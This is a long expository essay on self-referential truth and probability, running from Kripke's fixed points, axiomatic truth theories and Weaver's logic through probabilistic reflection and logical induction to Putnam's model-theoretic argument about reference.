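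The fixed-point language also contains the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy. The predicate "is true and does not contain the word 'true'" has no gaps and serves as Tarski's lowest truth predicate. You can define the predicate for each higher finite level from the one below it. If the construction starts from satisfaction instead of truth, the language has its own satisfaction predicate and can also describe which objects its formulas apply to.

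### What the language still can't express

Such a language can describe much more of its own semantics than a classical language can, but not all of it. The process never makes the liar true, so in a plain sense the liar is not true. The language can't express this, because "the liar is not true" is equivalent to the liar and so is also undefined.

Saying "the liar is neither true nor false" does not work either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in this language it is equivalent to "the liar is both true and false". This is because, under Kripke's rules, "A is not true" has the same status as "A is false", and "A is not false" has the same status as "A is true".

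Kripke concedes the point near the end of his paper. He doubts that any language can express everything that can be stated, and he defined the stages of his construction in set theory, not in the language itself. He writes that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." Words such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" also belong to the metalanguage. He finds this acceptable in a model of everyday speech, because people use "true" without reflecting on what determines its range.

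Adding the word "undefined" would not repair the language, because the language would then contain the strengthened liar: "This sentence is either false or undefined." If that sentence is true, it is false or undefined. If it is false or undefined, it is true. The argument that there must be a fixed point would also fail, because it requires sentences to stay true or false once they become so. "'Snow is white' is true" is undefined at stage 0 and true at stage 1, so the claim that it is undefined would start out true and then become false.

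According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames have in effect replied to this problem that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which a truth predicate doesn't need to express. That is a reasonable defence of Kripke's account of the word "true", but it doesn't help show that a language can express its whole semantics, because the unexpressed fact is about which of the language's sentences are true.

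Hartry Field adds an operator, "determinately", so that one can state that the liar is not determinately true. Describing the status of "This sentence is not determinately true" then requires a stronger operator, and Field provides infinitely many. They all belong to one language, which is an advance on Tarski, but one must still keep moving to a stronger operator, much as Tarski had to keep moving to a stronger language.

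Graham Priest gives up the rule that everything follows from a contradiction and accepts that the liar sentence is both true and false. His theory can express the liar sentence's status, but critics reply that it has trouble expressing that an ordinary sentence is only true.

Other philosophers, including Charles Parsons and Tyler Burge, hold that the meaning of "true" shifts with context. In Burge's version, context sets the word's level. When we conclude that the liar sentence has no proper status at one level, we move to a wider level at which it is true. This keeps Tarski's levels but doesn't require speakers to choose them.

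Kripke mentions a simpler change, "closing off" the truth predicate by making T false of every sentence it isn't true of. "The liar is not true" is then true. But the liar is equivalent to that sentence, so the liar is now true too, although T is false of it. T still describes which sentences were true before the change, so you need another predicate to describe truth in the new language.

### Two axiom systems that keep classical logic

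The closed-off language has no gaps, so classical logic applies to its truth predicate. This suggests returning to the idea of adding axioms for "true", which a system could use without the set theory Kripke needed for his stages.

- Negation: "not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
- Iteration: "A is true" is true if and only if A is true.

The negation and iteration principles contradict each other. Let L be a name for the sentence "L is not true". Then L is true if and only if "L is not true" is true, since L is that sentence. By the negation principle, that holds if and only if "L is true" is not true. By the iteration principle, that holds if and only if L is not true.

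For each principle, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) describes the best-known system that keeps it. Both systems include the usual axioms of arithmetic.

The Kripke-Feferman system, named after Kripke and the logician Solomon Feferman, keeps the iteration principle but replaces the negation principle with a separate axiom for each kind of negated sentence. For example, "not (A and B)" is true if and only if "not A" is true or "not B" is true. These axioms describe Kripke's fixed points. The system proves that either the liar and its negation are both true or neither is, but it leaves open which.

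Trying to settle the matter with a further axiom causes trouble. If you add an axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation, the system proves that the liar is not true. That statement is equivalent to the liar, so the system also proves the liar, a sentence it has proved not to be true. If you add instead that every sentence or its negation is true, the system proves that the liar is true and also proves the liar's negation. One can defend the first result by taking "true" to mean "true and grounded", since the liar is not grounded. On that reading, though, the system still has theorems to which its own truth predicate does not apply.

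The Friedman-Sheard system, named after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, keeps the principle for negation and has similar ones for "and", "or", "every" and "some". It replaces iteration with two rules. If the system proves A, you may infer "A is true", and if it proves "A is true", you may infer A. The system proves that either the liar or its negation is true, but if it proved either one, these rules would lead to a contradiction.

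McGee showed that this system has a different defect. The example is a series of sentences that starts with M, "Not every sentence in this series is true", and continues with "M is true", "'M is true' is true", and so on.

1. Suppose M does not hold. Then every sentence in the series is true, including M.
2. The later sentences in the series are true as well. They attribute truth to M, to "M is true", and so on, so together they are all the instances of the generalisation "every sentence in the series is true".
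3. In this system a generalisation is true if all its instances are. So "every sentence in the series is true" is true.
4. That generalisation is the negation of M. By the negation principle, M is not true, which contradicts step 1. The system therefore proves M.
5. From M, the first rule yields "M is true", then "'M is true' is true", and so on. The system thus proves of each sentence in the series that it is true, but it has also proved M, which is the claim that at least one of them is not.

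Logicians call a system like this ω-inconsistent (omega-inconsistent). For some property, it proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, and it also proves that some number lacks it. This doesn't produce an ordinary contradiction, because a finite proof can't combine infinitely many cases. But the theorems can't all be true of the natural numbers. An agent using the system would believe that some sentence in the series is an exception, but could prove of any particular sentence that it isn't. The system's theorems of pure arithmetic are still all correct, so the fault affects only sentences that contain "true".

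| | Kripke-Feferman | Friedman-Sheard |
|---|---|---|
| Negation principle | Dropped | Kept |
| Iteration principle | Kept | Replaced by two rules about theorems |
| The liar | True if and only if its negation is true | Either it or its negation is true, but the system can't prove which |
| Levels of Tarski's hierarchy it can recover | All the finite ones and many infinite ones, up to the ordinal ε₀ | The finite ones only |
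| What goes wrong | It can't assume that everything it proves is true | ω-inconsistency |

Newer classical systems add the word "determinate" and accept the T-sentence of every determinate sentence. They can prove that the liar is not determinate, which the basic Kripke-Feferman system cannot. But the logicians William Reinhardt and Andrew Bacon observed that any classical system of this kind also proves some sentence that it classifies as not determinate.

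An example is the sentence C: "If C is determinate, then C is not true." Suppose C is determinate. Then its T-sentence holds, so C is true if and only if it is not true. This is a contradiction, so C is not determinate. That makes the "if" part of C false, so C holds. The system therefore proves both C and that C is not determinate. The same argument applies to any word that picks out sentences whose T-sentences hold, so a classical system can't use such a word to describe all its own theorems.

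### Weaver's case for a different logic

In *Truth and meaningfulness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2025) argues that classical logic is the wrong logic for reasoning about self-applied truth. Suppose a function gives every meaningful sentence the value t if it holds and f if it doesn't. A language that can refer to this function can contain the sentence "The function gives this sentence the value f." Weaver regards that sentence as undeniably meaningful, but either value leads to a contradiction. He concludes that some meaningful sentences have no definite truth value, and that reasoning about self-applied truth requires intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "A or not A" for every sentence A.

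Kripke could accept most of this argument. His construction also has meaningful sentences without truth values, and he handles them with Kleene's rules. So the argument counts against giving every meaningful sentence one of two values, but it doesn't show that intuitionistic logic is the only alternative.

Intuitionistic logic doesn't remove the paradox on its own, either. Assuming that the liar sentence is true leads to a contradiction, so the sentence is not true, which is what it states. This version of the argument doesn't use "A or not A", and an intuitionist accepts its logical steps.

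Weaver blocks it by accepting a T-sentence only when the sentence it concerns is meaningful. To explain whether the liar is meaningful, he uses the notion of assertibility. A sentence is assertible if we are rationally compelled to affirm it. Weaver accepts that if a meaningful sentence holds, it is assertible, because he thinks a mathematical statement can't be true until we have adopted axioms that prove it. He rejects the converse as a general law because we keep adopting new axioms, with no outside guarantee that they will stay consistent. He therefore won't affirm even that if "0 = 1" is assertible, then 0 = 1.

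Weaver's test case is the sentence "If this sentence is assertible, then 0 = 1." Suppose it is not assertible. Then its "if" part is false, so the sentence holds and is therefore assertible. So we can't deny that it is assertible. Now suppose it is assertible. Then "0 = 1" is assertible too, but without the general law that what is assertible holds, we can't conclude that 0 = 1. Weaver calls a claim "anomalous" if we can't deny it but affirming it would make "0 = 1" assertible. The claim that the liar sentence is meaningful is also anomalous.

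Weaver proves these results about the liar within his own system, so the system describes its problem cases better than Kripke's language does. He also reports a proof that the system is consistent. But it does not settle whether the liar is true, or even whether the liar is definitely meaningful or meaningless. Adding the principle that no falsehood is ever assertible would make the system inconsistent, because the test sentence would then yield a proof that 0 = 1. An agent that reasoned in Weaver's way could prove many things, but it could not adopt the general principle that whatever it is rationally compelled to accept is so.

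## The view that approximate self-knowledge is enough

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed replacing the truth predicate with a symbol for the probabilities that a system assigns to its own sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* quotes their objection to truth-value gaps, which is that nothing limits how many sentences stay undefined, and these include many useful claims about the language itself as well as the paradoxes. They argued that most claims that matter are uncertain anyway, so little is lost if a few paradoxical sentences also get a probability between 0 and 1.

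Yudkowsky explained in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the group's goal was an AI that could trust a successor using the same mathematics, which Löb's theorem seems to prevent. He warned that their result did not yet solve that problem.

### The reflection principle

Let P be a function that assigns a probability to every sentence. P is coherent if you can spread a total weight of 1 over the interpretations of the language so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the combined weight of the interpretations in which φ is true. Contradictions then have probability 0, and P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B). The proposal also requires P to assign probability 1 to every theorem of some background theory, such as set theory.

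The language has a symbol, Prob, that is supposed to stand for P. Coherence alone doesn't make the symbol match the function. A coherent P could give "snow is white" probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the claim that Prob("snow is white") is 0. The probabilistic reflection principle rules this out:

For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

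If the heating agent is 90% confident that the room is at 20 degrees, it must be certain that its confidence is between 89% and 91%, between 89.99% and 90.01%, and so on for every margin, but it need not be certain that its confidence is exactly 90%.

Yudkowsky illustrates the need for a margin with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." In the formal version, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G provably equivalent to Prob(⌜G⌝) < 0.3.

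1. Suppose P(G) is above 0.3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that Prob(⌜G⌝) is above 0.3, so it is certain that G is false. Then P(G) is 0, which is not above 0.3.
2. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. The system is then certain that Prob(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3, so it is certain of G. Then P(G) is 1, which is not below 0.3.
3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3.
4. Suppose the system were also certain that Prob(⌜G⌝) is exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0.

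Exact self-knowledge therefore leads to a contradiction, but under the reflection principle the argument stops at step 3. The system assigns probability 1 to Prob(⌜G⌝) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001. G holds exactly when Prob(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3, and the system assigns that a probability of 30%.

These two beliefs are compatible because P spreads its weight over all interpretations of the background theory, including those with extra "infinite" numbers. In such an interpretation, 1 divided by an infinite number is positive but smaller than every ordinary fraction. A narrow enough margin would exclude Prob(⌜G⌝) being below 0.3 by any ordinary fraction, but no margin excludes a difference this small. The interpretations in which Prob(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3 by such an amount have a combined weight of 30%.

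P(G) is 0.3, so G is false if Prob is read as the real function P. The system thus gives a probability of 30% to a false claim about itself. The result is worse with a threshold of 1. Let H be equivalent to Prob(⌜H⌝) < 1. If P(H) were below 1, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to H, which is a contradiction. So P(H) is 1, and the system assigns probability 1 to the false claim that P(H) is below 1. Its error about the value of P(H) is smaller than any positive fraction.

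### Why such a function exists

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and the sentence G illustrates how it works. For each candidate value x of P(G), we can ask what probability a coherent system could give G if it assigned probability 1 to Prob(⌜G⌝) being within any given margin of x, however small. If x is below 0.3, the answer is 1. If x is above 0.3, the answer is 0. If x is exactly 0.3, the margins don't settle which side of the threshold Prob(⌜G⌝) is on, so any answer from 0 to 1 is allowed. On a graph, the answers form a line at height 1 that drops vertically at 0.3 and continues at height 0. The diagonal, where the answer equals the candidate, crosses the vertical part at 0.3.

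The full proof does this for all sentences at once.

1. Let A be the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to the background theory. A is not empty, and the average of any two functions in A is also in A. It is also compact, which here means that every sequence of functions in A has a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to a function in A.
2. For each P in A, let F(P) be the set of functions in A that are certain of every correct claim of the form a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b about P. F(P) is not empty, because you can always interpret Prob as P itself. It also contains the average of any two of its members.
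3. Suppose P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and that Q₁ from F(P₁), Q₂ from F(P₂), and so on converge to Q. If a < P(φ) < b, the same holds for Pₙ from some point on, so Qₙ gives probability 1 to the claim a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b from that point on. Hence Q does too, and Q is in F(P).
4. By Kakutani's theorem, some P is a member of its own F(P), so it obeys the reflection principle.

Step 3 would fail for exact claims, because a sequence of numbers can converge to 0.3 without reaching it. In step 2, the background axioms must not mention Prob, because an axiom that did might be false when Prob is interpreted as P. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same theorem to construct reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

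### Has the metalanguage returned?

A critic who commented on Yudkowsky's post suspected that the theorem "might sneakily introduce a meta-language". He pointed out that, as printed, it covered only sentences that don't contain Prob, so a function whose only values are 0 and 1 would satisfy it trivially. Those who replied agreed, but explained that this was a misprint and the proof covers the whole language. Such a function fails there because of sentences like G, for which the reflection principle would force a value of 0 up to 1 and a value of 1 down to 0.

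The critic also objected that the language doesn't define P. Correcting the misprint doesn't answer this, and Yudkowsky acknowledges in his post that the proof shows only that P exists, not how to compute it. The theorem describes P in ordinary mathematics, just as Kripke described his stages in set theory. The language itself has only an undefined symbol for P and a collection of correct beliefs about it. This is less than a definition but more than a language with gaps offers, since every sentence has a probability and the system can represent that probability correctly to within any margin of error.

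Another commenter asked whether the principle constrained P at all, since P might be certain of every claim about Prob. One author replied that coherence forbids this, because some of those claims contradict each other. He was content to give up exactness, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either.

A more serious problem appeared when researchers tried to express the reflection principle in the language. Let I be the sentence "Prob is coherent and obeys the reflection principle", where coherence includes giving probability 1 to the background theory. No coherent function that obeys the principle can give I a positive probability. Suppose P(I) is 10%, and let K be a sentence equivalent to Prob(⌜K⌝) < 0.95.

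1. By the same reasoning as for G, P(K) is 0.95.
2. The system can carry out that reasoning itself, with I as an assumption. It therefore proves that if I holds, Prob(⌜K⌝) is exactly 0.95, which makes K false.
3. So I and K can't both hold, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But 0.10 and 0.95 add up to 1.05.

The same contradiction arises for any positive value of P(I) if the threshold in K is close enough to 1. P(I) must therefore be 0, which means the system is certain that it lacks a property it has. This rules out an approach researchers had hoped would work, in which a system gives its own reflection principle a small probability and then updates on it repeatedly. They also reported that a coherent function can be certain of I if it doesn't in fact obey the principle.

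Accuracy within any margin, however small, can also be too weak for making decisions. One commenter imagined an agent that can either take 5 dollars or accept a bet that pays 10 dollars unless a certain sentence is true. The sentence is like G but has a threshold of 0.1, so its probability is 0.1 and the bet is worth 9 dollars. Yet an agent that obeys the reflection principle can be certain that it will take the 5 dollars, because it believes the sentence would probably be true if it bet. This conditional probability is the probability that the agent bets and the sentence is true, divided by the probability that the agent bets. Both are within every margin of 0, so the reflection principle doesn't determine their ratio.

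### Self-referential probability with gaps

Philosophers studying rational belief had reached similar paradoxes. A traditional principle of introspection holds that if you are certain of something, you are certain that you are certain of it. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) adds this principle to a weak system of axioms for self-applied probability and derives a contradiction from the sentence λ, "λ does not have probability 1."

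The sentence λ states that λ does not have probability 1. Suppose λ has probability 1. By introspection, the sentence "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to the negation of λ, and a sentence and its negation can't both have probability 1. So λ does not have probability 1. This is what λ states, so the system has proved λ. But the system gives probability 1 to its theorems, so λ has probability 1. The contradiction depends on making introspection an axiom, so that its consequences count as theorems. Introspection might still hold for every sentence in some interpretation of the original system.

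In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore avoids the contradiction by extending Kripke's construction to probability. She begins with a set of possible worlds and, for each world, the probabilities that an agent there gives to the others. The probability of an ordinary sentence comes from the worlds in which it is true, and later stages of the construction settle claims about those probabilities. For a paradoxical sentence, the construction may establish only that its probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

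Campbell-Moore restates introspection with a truth predicate. Roughly, if it is *true* that your probability for φ is at least 70%, then you are certain that this is true. This version is consistent because it doesn't constrain claims to which "true" doesn't apply. Her agent can therefore accept introspection as a general principle, unlike a system that obeys the 2013 principle. But with this approach, some sentences no longer have a definite probability, the kind of gap Christiano and his co-authors wanted to avoid.

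*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) combines probability with a different theory of truth. The revision theory starts with a guess about which sentences are true and repeatedly revises it using the T-sentences. "0 = 0" soon settles on true, while the liar sentence switches between true and false forever.

### Which probability functions a language can define

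*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines whether a system whose language includes arithmetic could at least define its own probability function, even if the function is hard to compute. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a logic of scientific reasoning to have a rich language and probabilities that a machine could use. The paper shows that these aims conflict.

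In a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. Arithmetic can't define such a probability function, because "has probability 1" would then define truth for arithmetical sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

Requiring certainty only about what Peano arithmetic proves does not help if the function also meets Gaifman's condition. This condition says that the probability of "some number has property F" is the limit of the probabilities of "0 has F", "0 or 1 has F", "0, 1 or 2 has F", and so on, which seems reasonable because those are all the ordinary numbers. Mercier and colleagues prove that any function that meets both requirements gives 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Calculation settles the simplest sentences, and the condition then settles each level of complexity from the one below. Arithmetic can't define such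 a function, because it can't define its own truth.

The sentence G shows that the 2013 function must violate this condition. For each ordinary number n, the system gives probability 0 to the claim that Prob(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3 by at least 1/n. Yet it gives probability 0.3 to the claim that Prob(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3, and if the background theory includes ordinary facts about real numbers, this claim implies that Prob(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3 by at least 1/n for *some* n. This resembles the ω-inconsistency of the Friedman-Sheard system.

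Without Gaifman's condition, arithmetic can define coherent probability functions that assign 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic. To build one, Mercier and colleagues go through all the sentences in order and add each one to the theory, or its negation if the sentence would cause a contradiction. Assigning 1 to every sentence added and 0 to the rest gives a coherent function. Mixing several such functions gives one with intermediate probabilities. A program can compute approximations that converge to each of these probabilities, but it can't compute how close it is at any stage. Mercier and colleagues consider this of no practical use.

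No program can compute such a function to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic and choose each sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of its choices above 0. At least one option always does so, and the program would eventually find one that does. The choices would form a consistent theory that settles every sentence of arithmetic and that a program can list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. The 2013 function is therefore uncomputable if its background theory includes Peano arithmetic, because on arithmetical sentences it is a function of this kind.

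### Logical induction

A computable system must therefore be uncertain about some theorems. This is normal for a mathematician who has not yet found a proof, or a computer that has not finished a calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that handles such uncertainty and whose beliefs about itself become more accurate over time.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. Each day a program sets new prices, traders buy and sell at those prices, and a separate process adds more theorems to a list. A trader *exploits* the market if, across the outcomes that the theorems listed so far leave open, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The program is a logical inductor if its prices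 can't be exploited by any trader whose strategy can be computed in a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.

If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the price of the claim "the nth digit of π is 7" should settle near 10 cents as n grows. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share in each such claim, pay out on about a tenth of them, and make money indefinitely.

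Suppose a program that must set such prices faces a single trader whose strategy it knows. Consider a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, while keeping every price between zero and a dollar. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's generalises, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, anything the trader still buys costs a dollar and anything it still sells earns nothing, so it can't make a profit.

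The program searches for fractions close enough to those prices that the trader can gain at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on, which adds up to less than a dollar. To deal with all fast traders, it gives them budgets, gradually combines them into one large trader, and sets its prices to limit that trader's gains.

Brouwer's theorem requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that bought G whenever its price was below 30 cents and sold it at 30 cents or above would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders, so the market doesn't have to withstand traders that can act on infinitely precise price differences.

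### What a logical inductor learns about itself

The inductor is computable, so the language can describe its prices, and traders can bet on claims about them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove an introspection theorem about sequences of such claims, for example "on day n, the price of φₙ is between 60 and 80 cents", where a fast program can write out the sentences φₙ. The inductor's probability for the claim approaches 1 on days when the price is inside the range by a small margin, and 0 on days when it is outside by that margin. The margin can shrink towards zero as the days pass, but the theorem doesn't cover prices at the edges of the range.

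Paradoxical sentences fall exactly on such an edge. For each day n, let Gₙ be equivalent to "on day n, the price of Gₙ is below 30 cents". The price of Gₙ on day n converges to 30 cents as n grows. If it were below 25 cents on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could profit without limit by buying them. If it were above 35 cents on infinitely many days, those sentences would be false, and a trader could profit without limit by selling them. The same argument works for any gap around 30 cents, however small, and for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

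Each Gₙ has a definite truth value, which you can find after day n by checking that day's price. No infinitesimals are involved. The price is slightly below 30 cents on some days and not on others, and no fast trader can profit by predicting which. The proportion of true sentences keeps returning close to 30%, so even here it matches the inductor's probability.

| | The 2013 function | A logical inductor |
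|---|---|---|
| Form | One fixed set of probabilities | New probabilities every day |
| Coherent | Yes | Only in the limit |
| Computable | Not if the background theory includes Peano arithmetic | Yes, on each day |
| Knowledge of its own probabilities | Every sentence, within any margin | Sequences that a fast program can write out, with errors that shrink over time |
| The 30% sentence | Exactly 0.3 | Approaches 0.3 |

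The inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Its probability for φ, given that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, is eventually at least about 95%, even if it currently considers φ unlikely. Its current probability for a sentence also approaches the probability it expects to assign at any later date, since traders could profit from a predictable change.

This self-trust has a sensible exception. Let φ be the claim that the inductor's probability for φ on a certain later day will be below 50%. Assuming that this probability will be *exactly* 50%, φ is false, so the inductor gives it a probability near 0 instead of adopting the later value. Assuming only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, the inductor gives φ a probability of roughly 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues state the self-trust theorem with a gradual threshold because a sharp one would make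 it false.

All these results are about the long run. You can't use them to determine whether the inductor's belief about one particular probability is accurate today, which an agent would often need to know before acting. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and their bounds on how quickly it learns are poor. The algorithm also has no method for choosing which questions to work on.

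### Confidence and truth

A logical inductor learns to predict which statements will appear on its list of theorems, and a statement can be true without ever appearing there. Suppose the inductor works with Peano arithmetic and Peano arithmetic is consistent. As n grows, it becomes increasingly confident that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than n symbols, and the same holds for any other limit that a program can compute from n, such as 2ⁿ. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent never approaches 1, because the axioms also have interpretations in which some infinite number encodes a "proof" of a contradiction, and no theorem rules these interpretations out.

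This is another failure to generalise from instances, like the 2013 function's violation of Gaifman's condition. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both become coherent in the limit and always become certain of a true claim about every number as it checks more cases.

The 2013 reflection principle is also about confidence. It connects the agent's confidence in a sentence such as "the room is at 20 degrees" with the agent's beliefs about that confidence, whereas a T-sentence connects the sentence with the room itself. If the room is at 15 degrees, the agent can be 90% confident that it is at 20, know its own confidence to within any margin, and still satisfy the principle.

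One way to make Prob track truth is to use the set of all true sentences that don't contain Prob as the background theory, which the theorem allows because it works for any consistent theory. P would then give every true sentence without Prob a probability of 1 and every false one a probability of 0, and Prob would match those values to within any margin. Only some sentences that mention Prob would have probabilities in between. This is the best case for MIRI's description of the result as a definition of truth. But selecting that theory already requires a definition of truth for the original language, and if that language has enough arithmetic, the definition has to come from a richer language.

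Neither approach accounts for what the words refer to. If "hall" had always referred to the kitchen and "kitchen" to the hall, but the agent had the same axioms and theorems, then its probabilities, its beliefs about those probabilities and the trades in its market would all be the same.

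## The view that symbols need an interpreter outside the system

If swapping "hall" and "kitchen" changes nothing in the heating agent's beliefs, something other than those beliefs has to determine which word refers to which room. On one view, this requires an interpreter outside the system. The best arguments for this view try to show that no description inside a system, however detailed, can determine what the system's symbols refer to.

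### A dictionary in an unknown language

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) compares a formal symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. Each word the learner looks up leads only to more Chinese words. After memorising the whole dictionary, the learner could recite any definition but wouldn't know which word means "rain". Harnad worries that the meaning of such symbols is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", just as the dictionary's meaning depends on readers who already know Chinese.

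Harnad's own solution, which doesn't require an outside interpreter, is to connect the names of some categories to the system's sensory representations of them and build the other symbols from those names.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument, named after the branch of logic that studies interpretations, is meant to show that no pattern among words is rich enough to determine what they refer to. If it succeeds, even a patient learner without senses could not work out what the words in the dictionary refer to by studying which words appear in which definitions, because more than one way of matching words to things in the world would fit the whole pattern. The same would be true of a library of Chinese books, although its pattern would be much richer.

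### Shuffling the referents

Suppose again that the hall and kitchen are warm and the cellar is cold. The agent's language has the names h, k and c for these rooms and the predicate W for "is warm". Now shift everything one place around a circle, from the hall to the kitchen, from the kitchen to the cellar, and from the cellar to the hall.

| Symbol | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
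|---|---|---|
| h | the hall | the kitchen |
| k | the kitchen | the cellar |
| c | the cellar | the hall |
| W | applies to the hall and the kitchen | applies to the kitchen and the cellar |

W(h) and W(k) are true under both interpretations. W(c) is false under both, because under the second, c refers to the hall and W no longer applies to it. "Every room is W" is also false under both, since in each there is one room that W doesn't apply to.

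Longer sentences also keep their truth values. The shuffle moved the names and the predicate together, so the simplest formulas come out true or false as before. By Tarski's clauses, the truth of every other sentence depends only on those formulas and on which rooms there are, and the shuffle doesn't add or remove any rooms.

The two interpretations agree about every sentence at every temperature if W means "comes just after a warm room in the circle" under the shuffled one. W(h) is then true under that interpretation if and only if the kitchen comes just after a warm room, which means that the hall is warm. If a thermometer in the hall makes the agent store W(h) exactly when the hall is warm, the entry is correct under both interpretations. Watching everything the agent stores, and when, would therefore not show whether h refers to the hall or the kitchen.

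Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, imagines exchanging cats and dogs in this way and adjusting all our other words to compensate. He gave another version in an appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), and Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates that version with three words and five objects.

### Interpretations with too few objects

A second version of the argument changes how many objects there are. It uses the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, which concerns first-order theories, whose variables range only over individuals. If such a theory has an interpretation at all, it has a countable one, meaning that you could list all its objects as first, second, third and so on. (The theorem assumes that you can list the theory's vocabulary in the same way.)

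Set theory proves that nobody could list all the real numbers. Yet if set theory has any interpretation, it has one with only countably many objects, including everything it counts as a real number. The logician Thoralf Skolem pointed out in 1922 that these two results don't contradict each other. In set theory, "nobody could list the real numbers" means that no relation pairs them off with the whole numbers. The countable interpretation doesn't contain such a relation, so the statement is true there, although someone looking at the interpretation from outside could pair its real numbers with the whole numbers.

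The axioms therefore don't determine what "uncountable" means. Putnam argues that the rest of our use of language can't settle it either. Even if scientists could measure a countable infinity of physical quantities, as accurately as they liked, at every point with rational coordinates, a countable interpretation could still fit all their results. Adding axioms doesn't help, because the theorem applies to the enlarged theory too. Adding variables that range over sets doesn't help either, because an interpretation can let them range over only some of the sets.

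The problem affects truth values as well as reference. Gödel once considered an axiom that all sets can be built up by a certain procedure, but later thought it false. Putnam proves that, for any countable collection of real numbers, some interpretation contains them and makes both this axiom and the usual ones true. Such a collection can code every measurement anyone could make. So if only theory and measurement determine which interpretation we intend, and our theory doesn't refute the axiom, nothing makes it false.

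Putnam then considers an ideal scientific theory that passes every possible test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* sets out the argument for the case where the theory is in first-order logic and correctly describes the world as infinite.

1. The theory is consistent, so by a theorem of Gödel's it has an interpretation.
2. By another form of the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, it also has an interpretation with exactly as many objects as the world.
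3. Pair those objects off with the things in the world, and let the theory's words refer to the things instead. The theory is now true of the world.

Putnam adds that words for observable things can keep their usual referents. It seems to follow that an ideal theory couldn't be false, although most people assume that even our best theory might be wrong about things we can't observe.

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis notes that this hardly needs the famous theorems. Suppose the heating agent believes that exactly one of the three valves behind a wall is leaking, and that this belief alone determines what "leaking" refers to. We can let "leaking" apply only to the valve on the left, which makes the belief true even if all three valves are dry. Lewis writes that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, as long as the theory is consistent and the world contains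 enough things. He finds Putnam's conclusion incredible and infers that something besides the theory must constrain reference.

### "Just more theory"

Causation is an obvious candidate for what determines a name's referent. Heat in the hall causes the agent's h entries and heat in the kitchen doesn't, so we might give the agent a rule that a name refers to the room whose heat causes the entries containing it.

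Putnam replies that the rule is another sentence, which we can reinterpret along with the rest. Under the shuffled interpretation, a room "causes" the entries that the previous room in the circle really causes. The kitchen then "causes" the h entries, h refers to the kitchen, and the rule is true. He describes adding a causal theory of reference to our total theory as "just adding more theory", which doesn't fix reference unless "metaphysical glue" already attaches the word "causes" to one relation. He treats "would" the same way, so mentioning what the agent would have stored in other circumstances doesn't help.

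Lewis answers that this misunderstands the proposal. A causal theory of reference requires each name to refer to the room that actually causes its entries, rather than requiring the interpretation to make a *sentence* about causation true. The shuffled interpretation makes the sentence true but fails the causal requirement, because the kitchen doesn't cause the h entries, whatever we let "causes" mean. An agent with no word for causation could meet that requirement, since the wire from the hall thermometer works regardless of the agent's vocabulary.

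This can look like begging the question, and Lewis, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, explains why. A sceptic asks how any word can have a definite reference, and someone answers that causation provides it. The sceptic then asks how the word "causation" got its reference. Repeating the answer begs the question, and a different answer invites the same challenge. The sceptic can't lose under these rules, but the causal account may still be true. If it is, the words that state it have definite referents because of the causal connection they describe.

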